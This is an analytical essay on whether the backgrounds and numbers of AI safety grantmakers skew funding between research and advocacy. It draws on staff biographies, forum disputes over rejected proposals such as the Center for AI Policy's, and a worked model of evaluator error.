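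He inferred a cause from the ratio by elimination. In earlier essays he had argued that more research was the wrong thing to fund, and he reasoned that if funders had no good grounds for preferring it, the preference must come from their own backgrounds and relationships. He compared advocates to builders and researchers to surveyors. One full-time surveyor helps everyone work better on a site with 1,000 builders, but it would be crazy for one person on a two-person site to do nothing but survey. He thought AI governance had far too many researchers, given that the country had fewer than 60 full-time advocates. He also listed eleven policies that academics had proposed but nobody had drafted in detail or presented to politicians.

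The comparison works only if research helps mainly by making advocates more effective. A funder who expects AI companies or regulators to use research directly has a reason to fund it that is unrelated to staff backgrounds. So does a funder who isn't yet sure which laws to advocate. Legal limits on funding lobbying would also shift money toward research, regardless of who was on staff. If any of these reasons is sound, there may be no bias for staff backgrounds to explain.

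Green-Lowe also had a stake in the result, since showing that funders couldn't judge advocacy would help explain why they had rejected his group. Anyone can look up the profiles, so his stake doesn't discredit them, but he alone chose the weights and decided who was a close call.

### Replies to the census

Some readers took the census to mean that Open Philanthropy had employed nobody with any political experience until it hired a governance expert in April 2025. The head of another nonprofit in the same community replied that this was a poor account of what had gone wrong. He wrote that people with more political experience had, if anything, seemed to him to make more mistakes. He argued that outsiders struggle to recognise expertise and that, after only a short time on the job, general ability predicts performance better than experience does. He also thought that specialists tend to bring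 their industry's bad habits with them. In his view, Open Philanthropy already dealt constantly with experienced people in Washington, including at the RAND Corporation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank it had helped to start. Its relevant teams had only about ten members, and it had to choose each of them for many qualities at once.

Green-Lowe answered that most people at those two institutions are also researchers. He used "political experts" to mean people who have worked on campaigns, served in government or led groups that try to persuade particular politicians to do particular things. He knew that funders asked outsiders for advice, but he doubted that informal advice could replace experienced staff.

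Another participant shared the critic's low opinion of experts in general but thought politics was an exception. He thought politics depended so much on local history and personal relationships that even a clever newcomer couldn't work it out from first principles. Someone else asked for evidence that general ability matters so much, because the research he knew of supported only a weaker claim.

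The participants disagreed about whether the missing experience matters, but did not dispute the tally. In terms of the worked example, the critic claimed that an able grantmaker's error in an unfamiliar field shrinks quickly once she starts working on it. If so, the ratio of past careers is a poor measure of how well a team judges proposals today. Neither side offered records of how funded projects had turned out, which would have been more useful than their impressions of each other's mistakes.

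### Experience at other foundations

Green-Lowe also checked the staff of the same five funders for experience in philanthropy outside effective altruism. He found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a mainstream foundation. Six people had worked at ordinary charities. One had spent a decade as a chief development officer, which is mostly a fundraising job, and three had led teams or done front-line work. The other two had briefly held roles that seemed unrelated to grants.

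Green-Lowe accepted that effective altruists are unusually good at choosing which causes to support. But he thought mainstream foundations were often better at choosing between grants within a cause, because they write down their criteria in advance. He had spent five years at HomeBase, an organisation that refereed applications for homelessness services in about 30 counties. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever could not be measured, and HomeBase published the final scores. Green-Lowe wanted AI safety funders to adopt a similar system, but to be free to overrule the scores if they explained why.

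Scoring of this kind would probably reduce familiarity bias more than the information gap. To favour a project they like, grantmakers might have to misreport whether it meets a written criterion, and Green-Lowe expected most people who work at nonprofits to balk at that. But a judge who doesn't understand Congress still can't tell which of two lobbying plans deserves more points. For advocacy, Green-Lowe suggested counting outputs such as meetings with politicians, favourable press coverage and edits to bills. An outsider can count meetings, but judging whether a meeting changed a senator's mind takes more knowledge. Homelessness programmes also produce results that a funder can check fairly soon, whereas Green-Lowe stressed how little feedback AI governance provides.

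His second count therefore bears on how funders run their evaluations, not on research versus advocacy or one discipline versus another, because a career foundation officer could have trained in any field.

### What grantmakers studied

His first count doesn't settle the question of disciplines either, because he sorted people by their work, not their degrees. The three legal scholars with the liability study would fall on the research side, along with machine-learning engineers, so if he's right about the bias, it should help the scholars.

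Staff biographies show academic training more directly, though only for some staff. Coefficient Giving publishes short biographies, including fifteen for people on its AI teams, five from each of three teams: AI governance, technical AI safety, and special projects for very rapid AI progress. These fifteen people are not a random sample of its AI staff. For example, the governance expert hired in April 2025 is not among them. The table counts people under every subject they studied, so those with joint or multiple degrees appear more than once.

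| Subject | Governance | Technical safety | Special projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social science, economics or public policy | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Philosophy | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Computer science | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Law | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Not stated | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Philosophy appears only in joint degrees, such as philosophy and mathematics or philosophy, politics and economics. Only one of the fifteen lists a computer science degree, which is a doctorate. Both directors of the technical safety team list economics degrees, one a master's and the other a doctorate. The person who led the technical programme in 2024 had a degree in electrical engineering and computer sciences, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

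Technical AI safety is one of Coefficient's main areas of spending, whereas these teams would lean toward economics, philosophy and physics if grantmakers simply funded the subjects they had studied. Either Coefficient's staff learned the field after university, or something other than their training sets the priorities.

Some grantmakers seem to have learned about AI research after their degrees. One grantmaker on the special projects team studied physics and mathematics, then worked as a research scientist at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. A member of the technical team, whose biography doesn't give a degree subject, had been a fellow at the AI company Anthropic. Including the computer science graduate, three people had worked in AI research before joining, two of whom could not be identified from their listed degrees alone.

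The governance biographies fit Green-Lowe's description better. Three of the five had been summer research fellows at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and a fourth had researched AI safety and policy as an undergraduate. The fifth, who joined in May 2026, came from the UK civil service. None of the fifteen biographies mentions lobbying or work on a political campaign, although short biographies leave things out.

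At least seven of the fifteen studied at Harvard or Oxford, including one who attended both. This is consistent with the Harvard and Oxford circle that a commenter pointed out to Muehlhauser.

Few of these fifteen people appear to have formal legal training. One member of the governance team studied in Harvard's joint programme in law and public policy, but none of the biographies lists a law degree. However, a colleague with a master's degree in social science has led investigations of grants for legal research, so the lack of a law degree has not kept such work from being considered.

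## Accounts from applicants and grantmakers

Staff biographies suggest which fields grantmakers might struggle to judge. Applicants and grantmakers have publicly described what happened to some proposals from those fields, usually while arguing with each other on online forums. The Long-Term Future Fund comes up most, partly because it gave outsiders more to argue about than other funders did, by publishing reports on its grants and giving some applicants feedback. Its prominence in these disputes doesn't mean it judged proposals worse than other funders did.

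### The 2018 question about qualifications

In 2018, a critic asked the fund's chair what qualified his team to judge research grants, since none appeared to be an expert in any research field. He replied that he had followed the field for over ten years. He also spent almost half his time on projects of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group whose board he had recently left. He had picked the other managers for their intelligence, knowledge and connections, including to likely grantees. When they didn't know enough about a subject, they would find outside experts suited to the grant.

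The critic thought this fell well short of what any other science would expect. A funder of vaccine research has to know whether the proposed methods could work, what the researchers would do if the methods failed, and whether another team is already trying the same thing. In the critic's view, only active vaccine researchers can answer such questions. One of the fund's advisers had a doctorate in philosophy, which the critic didn't think qualified him to judge AI research, or even most of philosophy. The critic suspected the managers would mainly ask whether applicants seemed trustworthy, enthusiastic and willing to work hard.

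Someone else pointed out that no university awards doctorates in safeguarding the long-term future. The critic answered that the managers could work like journal editors, who don't need expertise in every subject as long as they can find reviewers who have it. The critic added that if academics were prejudiced against the fund's goals, the managers could ask them narrow questions about method.

Both sides expected the fund to use outside experts, but they disagreed about who should decide when it needed one. The chair left that decision to the managers, who might not notice what expertise they lacked. In the worked example, an evaluator who trusts her first impressions funds almost a third of the unfamiliar proposals, many of them bad. Neither side named a grant that this team had misjudged, so the exchange is evidence of how the chair thought about qualifications, but not of how well his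 team chose grants. He counted closeness to grantees as an asset, and it probably helped him understand their work, but it also exposed him to the loyalties that Karnofsky had warned about. The dispute was about specialists and generalists judging research and did not cover advocacy.

### The 2022 complaint about policy projects

Four years later, a former grantee complained that the fund advertised for policy projects but almost never backed them. The only grant for influencing policy in the fund's reports had gone to the grantee's own project in the British Parliament in 2019. The grantee knew of five other applicants. One worked at an established think tank, three were groups hoping to start something like a think tank, and one was planning a mass campaign. All five had looked competent, but the fund rejected them, and at least one then found money elsewhere.

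Some applicants had heard that the managers saw serious risks but couldn't say what they were, or that an anonymous person had vetoed the project. The complainant also described an hour-long interview about whether all policy work was a waste of time.

The interviewer called this a caricature. He said he often asked people who wanted to do alignment research the same kind of question, because he wasn't sure anyone knew how to make progress there either. He admitted he was probably the fund's greatest sceptic about policy. He thought alignment research was more likely to work, and less likely to do damage if someone did it badly. However, he had led almost none of the fund's evaluations of policy grants.

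The fund regularly paid for policy research, including by doctoral students and the Centre for the Governance of AI, but its head set a much higher bar for projects that dealt with policymakers. She could recall only three such grants in the past year, two of them for new projects. A clumsy project might promote a harmful law, turn AI safety into a partisan issue, or convince officials that people who worry about the long-term future are unpleasant to work with. It might also discourage better advocates from approaching the same officials.

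Her account confirms the higher bar but gives a reason unrelated to the managers' training. But the two explanations are hard to separate. A manager who can't tell a careful campaign from a reckless one has good reason to fear both, so ignorance of politics would make advocacy look riskier than it is. An experienced lobbyist might also set the same bar after seeing campaigns go wrong.

For borderline policy proposals, she relied heavily on people who worked in policy, and found that they disagreed a surprising amount about which projects were good. The complainant worried that these experts' objections would add up. If two experts each object to 40 percent of good projects, and their objections are unrelated, only 36 percent of good projects get past both. Another manager replied that the fund rarely asked more than one or two experts, but he conceded that a negative opinion usually sank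 a policy or biosecurity proposal. He also thought the fund might consult more experts about policy than about other subjects.

One commenter noted that all four managers on the fund's website had computer science degrees and no policy experience. The website was out of date and omitted a new manager, who had worked in federal agencies, think tanks and campaigns. Another manager doubted that backgrounds mattered in the way the commenter assumed. He had done more forecasting than the other managers but was no keener on forecasting grants. The commenter replied that people who have chosen to work in policy will usually think better of it than people who haven't.

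The same colleague said he had ended up leading most of the fund's biosecurity evaluations, and didn't feel experienced enough to be very happy with his judgements. He was also a bit worried that none of the managers had done much hands-on alignment research. A grantmaker's account of his own information gap is better evidence than an applicant's guess about it. His account also shows that a computer science degree doesn't make someone an expert in AI safety.

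The complainant's count of grants is weaker evidence. Almost all policy applicants asked the fund not to publish anything about them, and the managers often referred promising ones to private donors, so a count of published grants would miss much of the support they received. The five rejected applicants were people the complainant happened to know, and nobody outside the fund could compare their proposals with the accepted ones.

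A manager later gave a more ordinary explanation, that the fund received few applications for policy, governance and advocacy work because people could get jobs at existing organisations instead. In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, a manager called it a major misconception that the fund avoided particular causes or places. The manager said that usually nobody from the neglected area had been a good fit so far, and sometimes nobody had applied. Managers with an information gap could honestly say the same. In the worked example, the evaluator recognises only 7 of the 159 good proposals from the unfamiliar field, so she would conclude that she had received very few good proposals from it.

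On this evidence, the fund favoured research over direct advocacy. Nothing in the dispute suggests that it favoured engineers over lawyers, and the three scholars with the liability study would have met the head's criterion.

### Like-minded people and leading experts

A researcher with experience in how diseases spread through the air was stunned by how little expertise effective altruists had in the subject, given how much attention they gave it, and said other experts shared the concern. To the researcher, effective altruists seemed to prefer advice from people who shared their values, even when those people weren't leading experts. The researcher thought this led funders to tend to support their friends, or friends of friends, instead of looking for the best people.

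A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund asked for examples of bad grants the fund had made or good applications it had rejected. The researcher offered to talk privately, and the manager accepted. This may have been tactful, but it left no cases in the public discussion for readers to check. The researcher also admitted having no clear idea how widespread the problem was.

The accusation that the fund had no real system for preventing conflicts of interest is easier to assess. One manager said that under its norms, managers would definitely recuse themselves over romantic partners, very likely over employers and housemates, and probably over close friends. For other relationships, managers disclosed the tie but could still take part. These norms cover friendship but not the subtler preference the researcher described, since a manager could follow all of them and still rely on a like-minded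 amateur over a stranger who had spent a career on airborne disease.

The remark concerns shared values in biosecurity rather than training in AI safety. Still, if managers prefer like-minded advisers, gaps in their knowledge could become permanent, because the people who could correct their mistakes would rarely advise them.

### The Center for AI Policy

The fullest account of a rejection comes from Green-Lowe, who described his dealings with funders in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts. Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in June 2023. CAIP wanted Congress to require independent audits of the most advanced AI systems and to let a small government office block the release of any system that did not satisfy the office. In CAIP's first two years, its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices and got edits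 accepted in three draft bills, none of which passed. In spring 2025, Green-Lowe appealed to the public because CAIP had about 30 days of money left. It had stopped operating by the end of June.

He published the main rejection emails from Open Philanthropy and Longview in full, so readers don't have to rely on his memory of them. Open Philanthropy wrote that CAIP's impact did not clear its "especially high bar" for advocacy organisations of its legal type. Such groups may lobby far more freely than ordinary charities, but US donors can't deduct gifts to them, and Open Philanthropy said this made money for them scarce. It also said there were now several good advocacy groups and too few donors to support them all.

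The rest of the email was about CAIP itself. Open Philanthropy thought highly of CAIP's policy ideas and saw that the group had some skill in educating policymakers. But it had doubts about the group's "political aptitudes", and found CAIP's lobbying record better than expected but still not strong enough.

That pattern has two possible explanations. Evaluators with research backgrounds may have recognised the part of CAIP's work that resembled research and missed the value of the rest. Or CAIP may have been better at writing bills than at winning support for them. An experienced lobbyist on Open Philanthropy's staff might have been able to tell which was true, but the governance expert it hired in April 2025 joined shortly after it made the decision.

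In a shorter email, Longview praised CAIP's work but said there were more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. Macroscopic Ventures wrote only that it had discussed the application with some of its grantmaking advisers and decided not to fund it.

The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter in March 2024 saying it had too many applications to give feedback. Three of its managers later gave Green-Lowe different answers. One, who had worked at CAIP until February 2024, considered political advocacy unpromising in general and thought CAIP wasn't getting the results he wanted. He offered several times to put his objections in writing but never did. Another said he didn't know enough about CAIP to have a strong view. The third worried that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that could wipe out humanity, and that it would give up honesty for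 influence. Green-Lowe sent him three articles in which CAIP had openly discussed human extinction, and got no direct response.

Only the second manager's answer clearly reflects a lack of knowledge. The first had seen CAIP from the inside, so unfamiliarity can't explain his low opinion of it. The third objected on principle, and a career in politics might have softened or strengthened that objection.

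The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported CAIP more than once before its recommenders turned CAIP down. One recommender told Green-Lowe that they weren't a Washington insider and had been "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Another had found more excellent US policy groups than there was room to fund. Others believed rival organisations had done more to change policy, but didn't say which changes they meant.

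Of everyone involved, the recommender who deferred to Washington contacts admitted most clearly to lacking information. Whether deferring was a mistake depends on who the contacts were. Green-Lowe believed, based on private conversations, that many of the people funders consulted were newcomers, such as first-time congressional fellows, but he didn't know whom this recommender had asked.

One commenter argued that small donors should be wary when every major funder has passed on an organisation, because funders often know things they have strong reasons not to publish. But the five funders that rejected CAIP may not have decided independently. At least one had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't a valuable opportunity, and others had consulted advisers. If they all relied on the same few people, their rejections might be little more evidence against CAIP than a single rejection would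 be.

CAIP's own failings could explain much of what happened. When a former employee who wrote reports for the group started writing about its closure, he believed that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy. Several people who knew the funders persuaded him that CAIP's shortcomings had mattered more than he thought. It had hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early, including a co-founder with many contacts in AI safety who left in spring 2024. Some observers thought that funders had mostly been backing him and lost confidence when he left. Green-Lowe agreed that the funders had put far too much weight on his departure.

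A shortage of money for advocacy also partly explains CAIP's difficulty raising funds. Many foundations, company matching schemes and charitable accounts cannot give to groups of CAIP's legal type. The former employee estimated that this ruled out about 38 percent of US giving. He was 90 percent confident that direct advocacy received between 1 and 15 percent of all AI safety funding, and someone familiar with that funding gave him a best guess of 2.5 percent. This kind of shortage would exist regardless of who worked for the grantmakers, but it doesn't explain why one advocacy group gets money and another doesn't. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund some lobbying, since it had recommended a significant grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another Washington advocacy group. Comparing the two groups still required political judgement.

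Researchers as well as advocates complained of vague answers. A senior director at the Brookings Institution with over 15 years of experience in public advocacy told Green-Lowe that Open Philanthropy had rejected his AI communications project without a detailed explanation after weeks of negotiation. Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, attributed a funding emergency partly to Open Philanthropy's limited engagement and said that it had missed the chance to respond to the funder's doubts. If researchers get vague answers too, vagueness is poor evidence of prejudice against advocates.

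### The debate over written criteria

Green-Lowe proposed that funders write down their criteria, give each one a number of points, as he had done with homelessness programmes, and show applicants their scores. Open Philanthropy already published six considerations for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but it weighed them "holistically". He could connect its email to at most three of them. He estimated that a funder giving $100 million a year to AI governance could spend about half a percent of that on scoring systems, enough for a couple of full-time staff.

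A lead evaluator at the Long-Term Future Fund gave each application a score between -5 and +5, and other managers could add their own. At one point, the average had to exceed 2.9, up from between 2.0 and 2.5 in earlier years. Green-Lowe didn't think the scoring helped much, because each score was still one overall impression, and a manager who preferred research could give it higher scores.

One grantmaker replied that applicants would game explicit targets. If funders counted meetings with Congress, advocates could arrange hundreds of pointless ones with junior staff. Green-Lowe proposed adding a score for the quality of the meetings. He compared the result to a restaurant inspection, where the easiest way to pass is to clean the kitchen. Kristoffersson made a similar case for letting applicants see their scores in *David Kristoffersson's quick takes*. He accepted that this could encourage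 gaming, but argued that if the criteria were good, people trying to score well would also send in better applications and design better projects.

The restaurant comparison assumes that the judge knows the subject, as a health inspector does when checking whether a kitchen is clean. A grantmaker new to politics may not recognise a useful meeting.

A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund rejected the idea of formal criteria and doubted that any functional fund had them. Green-Lowe gave counterexamples, including Ability Central, which makes grants to help people with disabilities. It gave applicants five times as many points for having disabled people in leadership as for showing that anyone needed the project. Green-Lowe would have weighted these differently, but he could say so only because the foundation had published its weights. The manager also said that the fund deliberately chose managers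 with different principles, and that a single set of criteria would erase those differences. Green-Lowe answered that each manager could publish a separate list.

Another of the fund's managers had once suggested measuring projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percent would count as 100 micro-dooms, whether it worked through research or lobbying. By 2025 he had concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best guesses. Green-Lowe replied that anyone who couldn't even estimate the order of magnitude didn't know enough to choose between individual grants.

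Nobody in the debate compared the results of grants chosen with and without a rubric. In the worked example, a rubric's effect depends on its accuracy. If it gave the evaluator a second assessment of every proposal, with an error of 1 that is unrelated to her own, she would fund 13.7 percent of familiar proposals and 9.0 percent of unfamiliar ones, instead of 13.2 and 1.3 percent. This would close most of the information gap, because extra information helps more with proposals she knows less about. If the rubric's error were 2, she would fund 4.2 percent of unfamiliar proposals.

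These figures depend on the checklist including something she couldn't have seen for herself. A count of accepted amendments might qualify, since congressional offices decide which ones to accept. But if she fills in five boxes from the same weak understanding, she will probably repeat the same mistake in each.

A rubric can reduce familiarity bias without any new information. If it halved the 0.5 bonus in the biased version of the worked example, the familiar field's share of the grants would fall from 75 to 65 percent. But the choice of criteria could bring the bias back. A team of former researchers might award points for publications and not think to award any for amendments, though outsiders could see the omission and object.

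CAIP's record shows how much depends on that choice. It would have scored well on its 406 meetings and 46 mainstream media appearances, and zero on laws passed. Green-Lowe blamed the lack of laws on an unusually unproductive Congress. One major donor did tell him roughly how it judged advocacy groups. It estimated how much good their bills would do and how close they had come to passing. He couldn't see why this counted against CAIP, whose bills were less likely to pass than most but would, he believed, do much more good. He and the donor could have agreed on the formula and still reached opposite conclusions by putting different numbers into it. Estimating those numbers takes knowledge of Congress that a rubric can't supply.

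A year after CAIP closed, *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (2026) reported, based on conversations with grantmakers, that major funders still seemed to have no explicit written strategy to judge proposals against. It urged Coefficient Giving and Longview to hire full-time strategists to work out what would have to happen for AI safety to succeed. The post also invited readers to support Atlas Computing, which was recruiting such strategists. A written strategy would influence funding earlier than a rubric, when a funder decides what to look for. If the strategy called for work on liability, a grantmaker would have a reason to seek out the three legal scholars, although she would still need help judging their argument.

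## Staffing and grants compared over time and between funders

Accounts of rejected applications mostly concern single decisions. If grantmakers' knowledge influences what gets funded, a funder's grants should also change when its grantmakers do. Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme is a useful case because it lost and rebuilt its staff between 2015 and 2025, and its leaders wrote about its staff numbers and giving.

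### Open Philanthropy's technical programme

Open Philanthropy did not cover technical research especially well in October 2023, though one might expect it to have done so from critics' claim that funders favour the fields their staff know. Ajeya Cotra wrote in *New roles on my team* (2023) that until the previous week she had been the only person there working mainly on technical safety grants. The biosecurity and AI governance teams had five people each, and the team that recruited and trained people for these fields had eight.

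Cotra thought a good team would know the most promising 5 to 30 percent of its field, have reliable ways to hear about newcomers, seriously consider a large share of the people it could plausibly fund, and review what its large grants had produced. She wrote that her own team fell far short of this. She hadn't had time to open an application form or get to know academics who might move into safety. She guessed that her coverage was considerably worse than the biosecurity and recruitment teams' coverage, but she didn't compare it with coverage in governance, the field at issue in the complaint about advocacy.

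The technical grants staff had seen a lot of turnover before Cotra joined. By 2020 or 2021, three people worked on these grants, and a fourth spent half their time on them. All three left in 2021, and for a while nobody was in overall charge. Karnofsky handled the larger grants, including those to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and a colleague handled the smaller ones. Cotra started in late 2022 and spent her first few months on applicants who had lost funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

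| Period | Staff for technical grants | Technical grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Three people and half of a fourth | Considerably less than $25 million a year |
| 2022 | Nobody in overall charge for most of the year | About $25 million |
| 2023, to October | Cotra alone until the last few weeks | About $25 million |
| 2024 | Cotra, later joined by a new team | $40 million |
| 2025 | The new team, still hiring | On track for $130–150 million |

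Cotra found it interesting that giving had risen while the staff shrank. The number of grantmakers didn't determine how much was given. A senior person can approve a large grant to an organisation they already know much faster than they can search a field.

The shortage did affect whose proposals were considered, and it would have hindered an unknown engineer about as much as the three legal scholars. In 2023 Cotra mostly renewed existing commitments and considered projects referred by her existing advisors. She held back from open calls because she couldn't have kept up with the applications. New organisations faced a higher bar, partly because nobody senior had time to work out how to fund them well.

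Peter Favaloro, who set up a second technical team to supplement Cotra's work, later agreed that a lack of grantmakers had limited technical grants too much, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. He also said that when Open Philanthropy tried to find out what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. This is some evidence that good projects were scarce, although people often put a plan together only once there is somewhere to send it, and the programme had no application form.

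Favaloro had already hired several junior grantmakers and expected to publish a call for applications within months. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* followed in early 2025. It offered about $40 million over five months, as much as the programme granted in all of 2024, and covered 21 areas of technical research. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest and were welcome even if they had barely thought about the topics before. By November, *Technical AI Safety Roles at Open Philanthropy* (2025) reported that the programme was on track for more than $130 million that year. Rosenfeld and maura (2025), in *Open Phil's GCR team is growing*, put the figure at about $150 million.

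Coefficient's total commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding also grew, roughly doubling between 2024 and 2025. If those totals include the technical grants, the technical share rose from about 24 percent to somewhere around 40 percent, which means that grantmaking by the team that had just hired grew faster than the rest of the portfolio.

That is what one would expect if grants follow staff, but the same decision led to both the hires and the grants. Cotra had written in 2023 that technical giving was far below where it should be and could easily double with more capacity, and the organisation hired people because it wanted to give more to technical research.

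The 2025 call gives more direct evidence of what grantmakers know. Open Philanthropy warned that its research areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and not a list of the most important ones. It marked eight of the 21 as favourites, four of them about attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses and building defences that hold up. It set a high bar for three others: new kinds of language model that are easier to understand, entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, and conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, which is probably the area closest to philosophy.

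The staff's knowledge therefore affected which proposals the funder asked for. This could still be sensible, since evaluators probably make fewer mistakes in areas they understand. The warning also concerns a choice between technical topics. It doesn't show that engineers won money at lawyers' expense, because the call wasn't looking for legal research.

Differences of outlook within a field can matter as much as differences between fields. An independent alignment researcher replied to Cotra's 2023 post that they felt helpless at the idea of applying to join her team. The researcher shared the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view of the alignment problem and expected that Open Philanthropy's leaders didn't, an obstacle that a technical degree wouldn't have removed.

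### The Long-Term Future Fund's workload

The Long-Term Future Fund was more open to applications than Open Philanthropy but had less staff time to assess them. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Its managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund. The chair thought that letting people apply at any time, instead of in three rounds a year, had brought in good projects that other funders would have missed, but it had also made the workload much harder to manage.

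The fund accepted 16 percent of applications in 2020 and 30 percent in the later period. In the worked example, a lower bar for funding would help unfamiliar fields most, so the growth may have made the fund more open to outsiders. But better applications would also have raised the acceptance rate, and the totals don't separate the two effects.

A participant in Zhang's discussion estimated that a year's grantmaking took the equivalent of 1.5 full-time jobs. If that is right, the managers had about 3,000 hours for 878 applications, or less than three and a half hours per application, including emails and paperwork. Someone who knows the field can probably form a reasonable view of a small project in that time, but someone who doesn't may only be able to work out whom to ask.

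By default, one manager now evaluated each application and the chair then reviewed it. Managers had previously discussed grants with each other much more, and with less discussion, a gap in one manager's knowledge was more likely to go unnoticed. The chair admitted that replies had become slower and less reliable, but had no particular reason to think the grants had got worse.

The fund had the most trouble recruiting managers in technical alignment, where it made many of its grants. Good researchers generally wanted to do research, and the chair wasn't convinced that they should give it up to evaluate applications. The argument about staff expertise depends on funders hiring from the fields they support, which this fund wanted to do but often couldn't.

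A former manager proposed choosing people from a wider pool who had more time and less expertise. This manager had left because of other commitments and hadn't returned, partly because they were sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. Adding another part-time alignment expert from the same circle would do little to address that worry.

### The grantmaker shortage of 2026

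By 2026 the largest funder, Coefficient, also said it was short of grantmakers, and it had far more money to give. In May, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* put Coefficient's expected AI grants for the year at around $1 billion. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that if Coefficient hired one fewer person, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

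Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, roughly estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people investigate AI safety grants worldwide. He had just left Coefficient's governance team, where he regularly saw proposals that might have deserved funding get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them.

He also said that the open call Coefficient had closed to free up staff was the one for AI governance. The liability study would have suited that call, and its closure left the scholars more dependent on a grantmaker noticing the gap they hoped to fill. Muehlhauser offered some reassurance, writing that much of Coefficient's success in creating new organisations had come from founders outside its staff's immediate networks.

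Grant money had been growing faster than staff for some time. Hazell compared old copies of Coefficient's team page and estimated that its program staff for catastrophic risks, including biosecurity, grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Technical AI safety grants grew five- or sixfold from 2022 to 2025.

Many readers doubted that a lack of grantmakers was the problem. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, replied to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, and his reply got more votes than the post. He named five organisations that he thought could use an extra $10 million. He said the fund's recommenders spent a month or two investigating and then moved millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this worked, and that the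 fund should stop if it didn't.

Another reader pointed out that Coefficient already funded nearly all of his five examples. Muehlhauser said Coefficient also already funded many of the groups in the fund's latest round, and that he was happy to fund them generously. He didn't recognise many of the others, and had private information that made him doubtful about a few. He expected his new hires to spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking.

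His answer provides a rough comparison of two funders with similar aims and different evaluators. Part-time recommenders and full-time program officers backed many of the same organisations. Perhaps these organisations were good enough that anyone would have chosen them, or perhaps both groups know the same people. Either way, the overlap suggests that replacing one set of evaluators with another from the same community would leave much of the list of grantees unchanged.

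Marcus Abramovitch assumed that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 on grants, which left 28 people per grantmaker, or roughly three organisations of average size. Many of the 1,400 worked for companies or governments and needed no grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was too low and that the relevant number was how many people could be working on AI safety if someone funded them. The grantmaker added that renewals could involve a lot of advice, such as help with key hires. Abramovitch wasn't persuaded, and thought that if money was plentiful and good projects were scarce, some grantmakers should go and run projects themselves.

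A later commenter in the same discussion narrowed this to whether active grantmaking works. If it does, more grantmakers can turn unspent money into new organisations; otherwise, they will mostly compete to fund the same few applicants. The commenter had seen no evidence strong enough to decide. Someone else named several organisations that arguably began through active grantmaking, but a list of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed.

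Applicants for the jobs were the angriest. Coefficient had extended its deadline because too few people had applied, and one participant then posted a rejection email that mentioned more than 1,500 applications. When asked why he didn't hire the runner-up, Muehlhauser said Coefficient wouldn't hire anyone below its bar for a role, partly because managers' time was also scarce, and others suggested that he hire more managers.

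According to the email, the candidates who stood out had meaningful previous exposure to AI safety, biosecurity or a nearby field, strong project ideas and a good written assignment. A lawyer could meet all three criteria, but the first favours people already in the community, whatever they studied. One commenter felt qualified to make grants in human intelligence amplification, a field few funders cover. They had messaged a couple of people to ask whether it was worth applying, but got no reply.

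### Too few evaluators or the wrong kind

A funder with too few evaluators needs more of them, and should see delays and missed projects in every field, including the ones its staff know best. If the evaluators instead have the wrong expertise, the funder needs different people, and should have trouble in unfamiliar fields even when evaluators have enough time. Open Philanthropy's technical programme in 2023 looks like an example of the first problem, because Cotra had a technical degree but too much to cover. The Long-Term Future Fund manager who led most of its biosecurity evaluations without feeling experienced enough is closer to an example of the second.

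The two problems also make each other worse. Suppose that in the worked example each hour of investigation adds an equally useful, independent piece of information. Halving the time then doubles the square of the evaluator's error:

| Time per proposal | Bar | Familiar proposals funded | Unfamiliar proposals funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| Half | 1 | 11.0% | 0.1% |
| Double | 1 | 14.4% | 4.2% |
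| Half | 0.5 | 27.0% | 6.7% |

When the time spent on each proposal is halved, the familiar field loses about a sixth of its grants and the unfamiliar field loses about nine tenths. A staff shortage can therefore skew funding toward familiar fields even if nobody on the staff is biased. More generalists would help, as long as they used the extra hours to investigate each proposal longer. A specialist whose error in the unfamiliar field was 1 instead of 2 would fund 7.9 percent of its proposals in the standard time. The generalist would need four times as long to be as accurate.

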